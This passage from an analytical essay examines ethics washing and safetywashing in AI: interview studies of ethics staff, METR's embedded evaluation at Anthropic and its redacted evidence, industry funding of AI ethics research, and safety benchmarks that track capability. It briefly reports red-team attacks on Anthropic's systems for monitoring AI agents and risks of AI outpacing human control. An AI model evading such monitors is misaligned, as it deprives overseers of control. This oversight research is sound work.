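Gebru and Mitchell were unusually prominent, so their departures may not be typical. Interviews with less famous employees give a better idea of the ordinary job. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for the employees responsible for handling ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. Outsiders wanted these employees to change the company, while the company wanted them to work within its existing habits of thought. The paper describes three such habits: believing that clever engineers can work out ethics for themselves, that a tool or checklist can solve most problems, and that the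 market limits how much a company can do about ethics. An ethics owner who accepts these assumptions can get things done, but may end up producing checklists rather than changing the company.

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila reported similar problems in 2023, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*. They interviewed roughly two dozen people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The companies' policies had little connection with what product teams did. Product teams cared about launch dates, and a delay requested by ethics staff could cost a colleague a bonus. Managers rewarded improvements they could measure, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Ethics staff without formal authority had to persuade one team at a time, and frequent reorganisations destroyed the relationships they had built. Raising problems was personally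 risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Smart worked at Google, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry.

Engineers describe much the same situation. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, draw on interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. Their main finding is that engineers have "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They know about the harms and often want to prevent them, but five things get in the way:

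| Obstacle | How it works |
|---|---|
| Fragmented responsibility | Many engineers work far from the people who will use the system |
| Compliance in place of ethics | Engineers leave ethics to tools and checkboxes |
| Incentives | Leaders reward speed over rigour |
| Money | Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation over time |
| Skills | Companies ask engineers for ethical judgments that they have no training to make |

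One engineer thought that all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training will not solve the problem. This is in some tension with the last obstacle they list, though they could answer that companies should bring in people who already have the skills, and they do recommend interdisciplinary teams. Their method, grounded theory, involves looking for a category that fits the interviews as a whole, which makes it less striking that they found the same pattern in every participant.

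People who volunteer to discuss the frustrations of their job may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The interviews also cannot show what the products would have been like without any ethics staff, and some may have been considerably worse. But the studies have very similar findings, even though they span seven years and cover different kinds of employee. They suggest that ethics washing seldom requires anyone to lie, because a company can hire sincere people with good intentions and then reward its other employees for ignoring them.

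### Evaluators at Anthropic's desks

Outsiders avoid some of these problems because a company cannot fire people it does not employ. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or check its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also called for slower AI development, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems.

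METR's earlier work for Anthropic often involved much less access. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic also gave it ten business days of access, which it used to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, but an evaluator in that position depends heavily on the company's honesty. In 2025, after reviewing a different Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

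The new promise drew two sharp attacks within days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks embedded evaluators will not work without the force of government, while granting that Amodei believes what he says. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that it is not.

### Who pays METR

Karpf sees a problem with paying evaluators either well or poorly. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn that much, he argues, the money will have to come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of it for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply to Anthropic. He concludes that evaluators will either pass through a revolving door or be outmatched.

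METR says donors provide nearly all its money, and a small part comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it cannot remove.

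Gyges does not think this makes METR independent. Tokens are the main thing the companies sell, so millions of dollars' worth of free tokens is a substantial gift, even if METR would never resell them. Gyges also argues that METR's cash is indirectly tied to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation METR split off from and a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood where the RAND money would go, but admits having no proof.

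METR's donation rule, as stated, covers the companies' employees, not their investors, so it does not address this concern. But it would be hard to control METR through one grant of that size. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

The social ties may matter more than the money. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close to a client would have to step aside. Very few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and most of them know one another. That explains how the conflicts arose, but evaluators can still be reluctant to embarrass their friends. METR could evaluate each company with staff who have no such ties to it, or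 forbid staff to take a job at a company for some time after evaluating it. American law has required a waiting period of this kind for some auditors since the Enron scandal.

### Enron and the banks

Karpf thinks that embedded evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, more than the supervisors inside banks. The comparison looks different for each of the four things an overseer needs:

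| | American bank examiner | Arthur Andersen at Enron | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to the bank's records | Staff worked in Enron's offices | Staff work in Anthropic's offices, by permission |
| Pay | A public agency, sometimes funded by fees that banks must pay | Enron, about $52 million in 2000 | Donors, plus free tokens from AI companies |
| Power to stop | Regulators can order a bank to end a practice, and fine it | Could refuse to approve the accounts | None |
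| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | Published an opinion on the accounts | Publishes findings, but Anthropic can redact evidence |

The Enron case supports Karpf's worry about pay and closeness better than his worry about legal force. The law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, and its auditor, Andersen, could have refused to sign. Andersen signed, while earning more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. METR takes no cash from Anthropic, so it does not have Andersen's most obvious reason to overlook problems.

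The comparison with banks is much less favorable to Amodei. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR's staff, as Gyges points out, know that Anthropic can end their access if they become too troublesome. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, particularly now that it has promised the White House to use an outside auditor, but it could hire another one. By the standard of Biddle and colleagues, METR's expertise is hard to replace, but METR is not central, because Anthropic could keep building and selling models without it.

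METR may never have wanted the role that Amodei gave it. In 2024 it said that it had not audited any company's models and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, responded to the new interest in evaluators with *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Andersen had accounting rules to apply, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what the rules should be while checking whether the company has followed them.

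### What Anthropic has put in place

On October 15, a month after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set out in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

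Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is more open to question than METR's because it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses use Anthropic's models. A firm that makes money when those models sell has a reason not to find serious faults in them.

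Gyges also objected that METR is too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. A few people cannot follow everything Anthropic does, but if they are skilled they can find important flaws. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI.

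METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI could automate AI research and development faster than people could control it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. However, METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15, so the warning was not very useful to anyone who wanted to stop something, and METR could not have done so anyway.

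A law giving embedded evaluators the right to stay would answer much of what Karpf and Gyges say about revocable access, but it would also have to give somebody the power to act on the evaluators' findings. Anthropic aims to have a proposal for government support of embedded evaluators by December 15, covering who funds them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

### The redacted evidence

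Bank examiners can keep their findings confidential because their agencies can act on them. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so nearly all its influence depends on what it can tell the public.

Also on November 5, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, starting on August 12, and that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The work began a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic was already giving METR some deep access when he made the promise. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised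 it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

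Redaction had been a much smaller problem earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and they made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the report. The two studies addressed different questions, but the contrast suggests that the deeper embedded evaluators go into a company, the less of what they find they can show to anyone else, because more of it will be secret.

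Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that sincerely feared a race and one that only wanted to win it would both keep such information from rivals, so the explanation is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on December 4, calling the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive". She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and said that Anthropic was still assessing the trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). A confidential copy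 would not help Anthropic's competitors unless somebody leaked it, so commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason to refuse this second request.

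## Company money and the academic study of AI ethics

University researchers ought to be freer than a company's own staff or the evaluators working in its offices, but technology companies supply some of the money researchers need for students, computers and conferences. Critics say this money has made the study of AI ethics more useful to the companies than to the people their products affect.

### How money can shape a field

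A company can change what a field thinks by choosing whom to fund, without telling any researcher what to conclude. Suppose ten honest people study a technology. Five think better software can fix its faults, and five think the law should ban some of its uses. A company gives grants to the first five and otherwise leaves them alone. The funded researchers hire students, publish more and get better jobs. Ten years later they are reviewing papers, choosing speakers and advising governments, and some of their students have become professors. Nobody has changed their mind, but most of the field now thinks that better software is the answer. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this process "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

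Companies can also fund research that is true but distracts from their own part in a problem. Coca-Cola funded work on how inactivity contributes to obesity, which drew attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see something similar in a Facebook study that argued users were more responsible for polarisation than the company's algorithm.

Funders sometimes set the topic before anyone applies. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on "fairness in AI". The foundation alone chose the winners, which protected applicants from favouritism. But a researcher who thought a product should not exist had to seek funding elsewhere or describe the work as research on fairness.

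Researchers also adapt to funders without any prompting. In *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection of critical essays, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues admit they noticed that AI ethics was "eminently fundable" at a time when their universities wanted them to bring in grants. Their own grant of 9,000 Australian dollars came from an academy funded mainly by public money and its members' subscriptions, so companies are not the only funders who can make a subject fashionable.

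### Ochigame's account

Rodrigo Ochigame's article in The Intercept is a detailed account of how this may have worked in AI ethics. He was a graduate student researcher for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. He left the group in August 2019, immediately after Ito first apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

From 2017 Ito financed projects through the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a $27 million initiative that the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center anchored. Most of the money came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. The fund's first director had been Google's global policy lead for AI. The fund helped create the conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), which became the field's main meeting.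 Ito told Ochigame that he informally advised Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should support. Ito once asked Ochigame for his opinion of a candidate, so a few acquaintances could influence who got funding in a new field.

The Media Lab also belonged to the Partnership on AI, the industry body. In April 2018 the Partnership's executive director told Congress that it was merely a resource for policymakers. That August, California enacted SB 10, a law to abolish cash bail, the system that keeps defendants in jail until trial if they cannot pay. Courts would instead rely more on algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime. The state's Judicial Council had to address bias in these tools. In November the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement to the council, because "we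 believe there is room to impact this legislation".

Ochigame and his colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such tools. In December he and three others objected to the draft. One wrote to Ito that the draft supported the tools by treating their faults as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that neither MIT nor the American Civil Liberties Union had any power in the Partnership, and that their membership served to make it look legitimate. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership and suggested giving the money to organisations doing more substantial work on the subject.

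Ito partly agreed. He complained to the hedge fund manager David Siegel, in their exchange about self-regulation, that "they water down stuff we try to say" against risk scores. But the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. In January 2019 Ochigame attended a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. According to Ochigame, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they said they had started with nobler intentions.

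This is the testimony of one insider, who had taken a side by volunteering for a prison abolition group in the coalition against the tools. But he quotes emails, and he declined payment for his article, according to a disclosure in its reprint in *Economies of Virtue*. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The emails are good evidence that some academic members, and Ito himself, thought the Partnership was softening the members' objections. They are weaker evidence for Ochigame's larger claim that companies promoted ethical AI as a lobbying strategy, because they fit equally well with a group that began sincerely and drifted.

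The Partnership also has a better defence than his account suggests. SB 10 was already law when its staff asked for comments, and the Judicial Council could make rules for the scores but could not repeal the law. The Partnership's final report, in April 2019, listed ten requirements that the tools largely failed to meet. It recommended that policymakers either avoid using the tools in decisions to jail people or find a way to meet the requirements. The law never took effect. Bail companies, which it would have put out of business, forced a referendum, and Californians rejected the law in November 2020.

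### Two questions about a risk score

A typical pretrial tool turns facts such as a defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates into a score for the judge. One can ask whether the score is biased, and also whether a score should help decide if someone who has not been convicted goes to jail. Computer scientists can work on the first question, which turns out to be an interesting one.

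Take two groups of 100 defendants, and suppose that the tool produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 10 |
| Of these, people the police later rearrest | 30 (60%) | 6 (60%) |
| People the tool labels low risk | 50 | 90 |
| Of these, people the police later rearrest | 10 (20%) | 18 (20%) |
| All people the police do not rearrest | 60 | 76 |
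| Of these, people the tool had labelled high risk | 20 (33%) | 4 (5%) |

The label seems fair in that it means the same thing in both groups, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are about six times as likely to have been labeled high-risk. In 2016 researchers proved that better engineering cannot remove this conflict. If the groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score cannot both mean the same thing for each group and make both kinds of error equally often in each. The dispute over the court algorithm that ProPublica reported on was largely about this conflict. ProPublica pointed to the unequal errors, and the company that sold the algorithm replied that its scores meant the same for Black and white defendants.

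Puzzles like this produced a large literature. Academics can publish papers on them, companies can build tools for them, and everyone can measure progress. But solving them would not settle whether courts should use the scores. The coalition against the tools, which included Black Lives Matter, argued that the scores perpetuate past policing patterns, since arrests depend on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. A researcher who took that seriously might study whether texting people a reminder of their court date works as well as jailing them. The findings would be useful but would give a software company little to sell.

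Still, the question about bias is legitimate. Judges make biased predictions too, and cash bail keeps people in jail because they are poor, so anyone who thinks a score might be an improvement needs to know what mistakes it makes. The 2016 proofs also helped the opponents. If a score cannot be fair in every sense, somebody has to choose which sense matters most, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice.

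### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 American newspapers. In it, they promised to cooperate with the people protecting public health. The industry then created a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986, that body claimed to have spent over $130 million on nearly 2,600 papers.

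Much of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and sought out work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

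The Abdallas find parallels in technology, including corporate money for ethics centres and Mark Zuckerberg's promise to Congress that a group of independent academics would study elections. They also note that the human rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, having seen no sign that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Google itself has argued that funding taints research. When a watchdog group criticised Google's payments to academics, the company pointed out that the group took money from Oracle, a competitor.

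The tobacco industry's motives are public because lawsuits forced it to release internal documents. No comparable set of documents exists for AI ethics, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research. They say they chose the tobacco comparison partly because it provokes a gut reaction, after well-meaning colleagues had failed to see how funding could influence anyone. That reaction may help teach the point, but it does not make the comparison more accurate.

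The two industries also funded different work. Tobacco companies paid for research meant to raise doubt about whether their product did harm, whereas much company-funded work on fairness documents the harm and proposes a fix. The cigarette filter may be a closer analogy for the fairness work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list filters, along with plastic recycling, among the partly effective remedies whose benefits industry has exaggerated.

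### Who was paid, and what they found

Abdalla and Abdalla measured how common the funding was among tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto by searching websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies. Of these professors, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The Abdallas could establish the funding of 33, and 19 of those (58%) had at some time received money directly from one of the companies. The number rose to 32 when they also counted professors who had worked for one of the companies or had their graduate studies funded by one.

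The figure for everyone working on AI at the same universities was also 58% (48 out of 83), so people who wrote about ethics were no more likely than their colleagues to have received company money. Companies were paying for AI research in general, which counts against the idea that they singled out ethicists. The conflict of interest remains, because someone who writes about the harms of facial recognition is in effect judging the funder, while someone who works on robot arms usually is not. The sample is also small, and the true share among those who wrote about ethics could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on the 16 professors whose funding is unknown.

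Counting papers instead of people gives a much lower share with industry funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% acknowledged money from industry and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit money. These figures include AI research of every kind and omit undisclosed funding. They are compatible with the Abdallas' results, since a professor may receive one Google award in a career and write most of her papers on public grants. However, a grant from the MIT and Harvard fund would presumably count as non-profit money, even though most of the fund's money came from technology investors.

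Companies also take part in research directly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle AI ethics and found that about 20% had an author from industry and 87% had one from a university.

These numbers do not show that the money changed anyone's findings. Researchers in medicine have tested for this by comparing company-funded studies with independent ones, and found that funded studies tended to favour the sponsor even when the methods were sound. An equivalent test in AI ethics might compare papers on the same product to see whether company-funded authors recommended technical repairs more often and bans less often. Neither the Abdallas nor Gnewuch and Ruas attempted this.

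The closest evidence comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49%, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the 295 papers mentioned a tie in the text, so fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them. Authors with ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms behave. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research on their users to research on themselves. But the data cannot show whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to people whose interests already suited the companies.

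Choices of method can also matter. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study that reported benefits to well-being. A study of Facebook and the 2020 election, which Meta conducted with academics, used a stricter one. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump after people left the platform, which was not statistically significant but would have been under the lenient threshold. Strict standards are normal when a study tests many effects at once, so there may be nothing wrong with the election study. The worry is that a company will require stronger evidence for harms than for benefits.

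Undisclosed ties matter most when academics advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* complains that a prominent 2025 paper on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. Some of these roles were well known in the field, but a legislator might not have recognised the names.

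### The FAccT conference

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) criticises corporate influence at the conference where it was presented. Six of the conference's eleven sponsors in 2021 were AI or technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms. Facebook also held a party during the 2020 conference in Barcelona.

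Corporate sponsors are normal in computer science. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) found that 168 of 172 leading conferences had at least one between 2000 and 2024. FAccT is unusual because its subject is the harm its sponsors' products may do.

The main example in the paper by Young and colleagues is an audit of Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Its software gives applicants tasks like those in an IQ test and scores how closely the applicants match an employer's successful staff. Under American guidelines, a selection method is suspect if any group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should. Researchers at Northeastern University checked the software against this rule and found that it complied.

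Pymetrics funded the audit and set its scope, and four of the resulting paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked there. The paper disclosed all of this and reported that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. FAccT accepted it in 2021, when one of the university authors sat on the conference's executive committee. Pymetrics has since advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is plausible but unproven. Their better point is that the audit did not cover whether employers should hire people for resembling their current staff.

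Others in the field shared the unease. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) surveyed 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers. One participant wrote that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Another hoped the conference would find a way for industry to contribute, because industry employed many good researchers. FAccT began requiring more detailed funding disclosures in 2022. Following the new rules, Young disclosed a recent internship at Microsoft and, with both co-authors, a social tie to the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

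### Computers and free labour

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, who had worked at Google for over a decade and helped to organise its employees' protests, focuses on data and computing power rather than grants. She argues that the AI advances of the 2010s depended less on new ideas than on enormous quantities of both, which a few companies controlled. Academics who want to work at the frontier therefore need access on the companies' terms. Whittaker compares this with the American military's hold over science during the Cold War. She was also wary of plans for a national computing resource for academics, because the government would probably rent it from the same companies.

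Dependence on companies for computing power may be harder to escape than dependence on their grants, because a professor can turn down a grant more easily than she can build a data centre. But it affects some researchers far more than others. Phan and colleagues, who work in the humanities and social sciences, say they mainly needed time.

A stronger argument, from 2023, is that AI ethics is a network of outsourced innovation. On this view, companies indirectly set the agenda for researchers they do not employ, then use the results to improve their products. The main example is turning principles into checklists and software, since a company can use a tool for measuring bias but not an argument against selling the product. Proponents of this view also hold that such research cannot make the industry more ethical because profit and ethics conflict too deeply.

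The first part is a fair description of some work on fairness, but the second does not follow from it. A bank that adopts a free tool for detecting discrimination saves money on research, and it may also turn down fewer Black applicants for loans. The argument is also mainly theoretical and does not measure how much ethics research companies use.

### Critics on the payroll

Ochigame concedes that part of this work has real value, and credits social scientists and humanities scholars in particular. He says that most of the well-funded work fits the industry's preference for voluntary or moderate adjustments over legal restrictions, but he gives no count. His description of AI ethics as a field "conjured by a corporate lobby" is too strong, because Latanya Sweeney of Harvard published an influential study of racial discrimination in online advertising in 2013, four years before the MIT and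 Harvard fund existed.

The institutions he lists also produced some of the industry's harshest critics. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, which took money from Microsoft and Google. The Berkman Klein Center, which shared the $27 million fund, hosted the working group behind *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green and Pham, 2021), a collection that includes Green's account of ethics washing and Bietti's defence of moral philosophy. Omidyar put money into both the fund and The Intercept, which published Ochigame's attack on the fund. danah boyd founded Data & Society, a research institute that began with a Microsoft grant. In June 2026, *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (boyd, 2026) announced a paper at FAccT on how the people who fund and build AI seek to sustain "networks of power and wealth".

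The best counterexample may be *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini was a student at Ito's Media Lab, Gebru worked at Microsoft, and they presented the study at the conference that became FAccT. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong up to 35% of the time for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM improved their software, the technical fix that critics of fairness research would have predicted. But campaigners also used the study to argue that the police should not have facial recognition at all.

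Criticism can be good for a company's image. During the 2020 conference, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop and held a fair for activist groups, including one that campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles. Young and colleagues call it the conference's most successful effort to include activists, and also think it made Google look radical. Both claims may be true. But if friendly and hostile research both count as evidence that company money serves the company, nothing a funded researcher writes could be evidence against the charge.

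## Safety research that also improves the product

Companies also employ their own researchers to make AI behave better, and they now mostly call this work safety rather than ethics. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used any form of the word "ethics". The articles from 2024 alone used "safe" or "safety" 687 times.

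One of those figures counts articles and the other counts mentions, so they are not directly comparable. Of the 16 articles, 11 used the word once and the other five used it no more than three times, for at most 26 mentions of ethics in a decade, against 1,688 of safety. Some of the 26 had little to do with ethics. The article that used the word most announced a new chief compliance officer, who had previously been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber.

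OpenAI's researchers used the word more when they wrote for other academics. It appeared in 31 of 180 papers and reports (17%). Elsewhere, Wilfley and colleagues give the number as 30 because they dropped one paper they could not reach through OpenAI's site. Two of the three papers that used the word most had co-authors from outside the company.

Word counts are good evidence of which words a company prefers, but not of what it means by them or what it does. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, mostly because engineers who train AI by trial and error call the system's rule for choosing actions a policy. And an article could discuss racial bias in hiring software at length without mentioning ethics. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing, which is odd, because a company can hardly hide behind the language of ethics if it barely uses it.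 Judging by their figures, if OpenAI is hiding behind anything, it is the language of safety.

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied what three large chatbot companies mean by "safety" in 75 of their public documents on the subject. They used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading for how language gives some people authority over others. The documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable. They described the risks as broad and urgent, and offered mostly remedies that companies run themselves, such as internal committees, constant monitoring and staged releases. De and colleagues conclude that this makes companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight, and they warn other researchers not to adopt the companies' definitions uncritically.

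Documents like these can show how companies present themselves, but not whether doing so has excluded any overseer. The reading also depends on what one thinks safety should include. De and colleagues include equal access and accountability, so they will find a lot missing from a document about preventing accidents. But they are right to be curious about releasing products in stages, which lets a company find faults while few people are using a model and also start selling it before finding them all.

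### Where "safetywashing" came from

The AI safety community was discussing this overlap by July 2022, when Adam Scholl posted *Safetywashing* on LessWrong, a forum popular with its members. The post opens with the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on its two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software tool in the world and called this plan the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would help with safety because it involved collecting feedback about what people want.

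Scholl proposed the word as a new one, but a commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. The Effective Altruism Forum post *beware safety washing* followed in January 2023. It described some ways a company might overstate its concern for safety, such as picking whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or showing off a safety team to the media without giving it much power.

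People can also mislead themselves. One commenter on Scholl's post had quit a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament. The commenter later admitted to looking for something that resembled a contribution to safety, with little idea of how it would lead to safe AI.

The community still disagrees about whether safetywashing requires intent. Some members hear the word as an attack on researchers' motives. Many safety researchers at AI companies worried about the danger for years before they took the job, so if one of them writes a useless paper, the simplest explanation is a mistake. Others reply that greenwashing is rarely deliberate either. A researcher whose employer stands to make billions from more capable AI can sincerely persuade herself that making AI more capable is safety work, and critics could hardly ever object to such work if they had to prove bad faith.

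The second group has the better definition of safetywashing, because a mislabelled paper misleads its readers whether or not its author was sincere. But people who use this definition should not treat safetywashing as proof of dishonesty. They should also be careful about whose idea of safety they are using. A commenter on *beware safety washing* described a researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy and works on preventing errors in medical AI. She is making AI safer, yet someone who cares only about extinction could accuse her of safetywashing.

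In the comments on Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, proposed addressing the problem with a questionnaire in which researchers who say that a paper reduces existential risk would explain how. Another commenter compared this to the safety forms for undergraduate psychology experiments, which most students filled in just before the deadline so that they could do what they had already planned. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written explanation at least gives critics something specific to attack. Two years later, Hendrycks and others tried to measure the problem.

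### How to tell a safety test from an intelligence test

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a benchmark presented as a test of truthfulness mostly measures how capable a model is, a company can improve its safety score just by building a bigger model. In 2024, Ren and colleagues investigated which safety benchmarks had this problem.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate just because its scores were more spread out. Next they combined each model's 12 rescaled scores, z, into a single number:

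capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights, w, are the first principal component of the table, which is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the models' combined scores vary as much as possible. In practice, tests that better predict a model's results on the other tests get more weight. The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, so a model that did well on one test generally did well on the rest.

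Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

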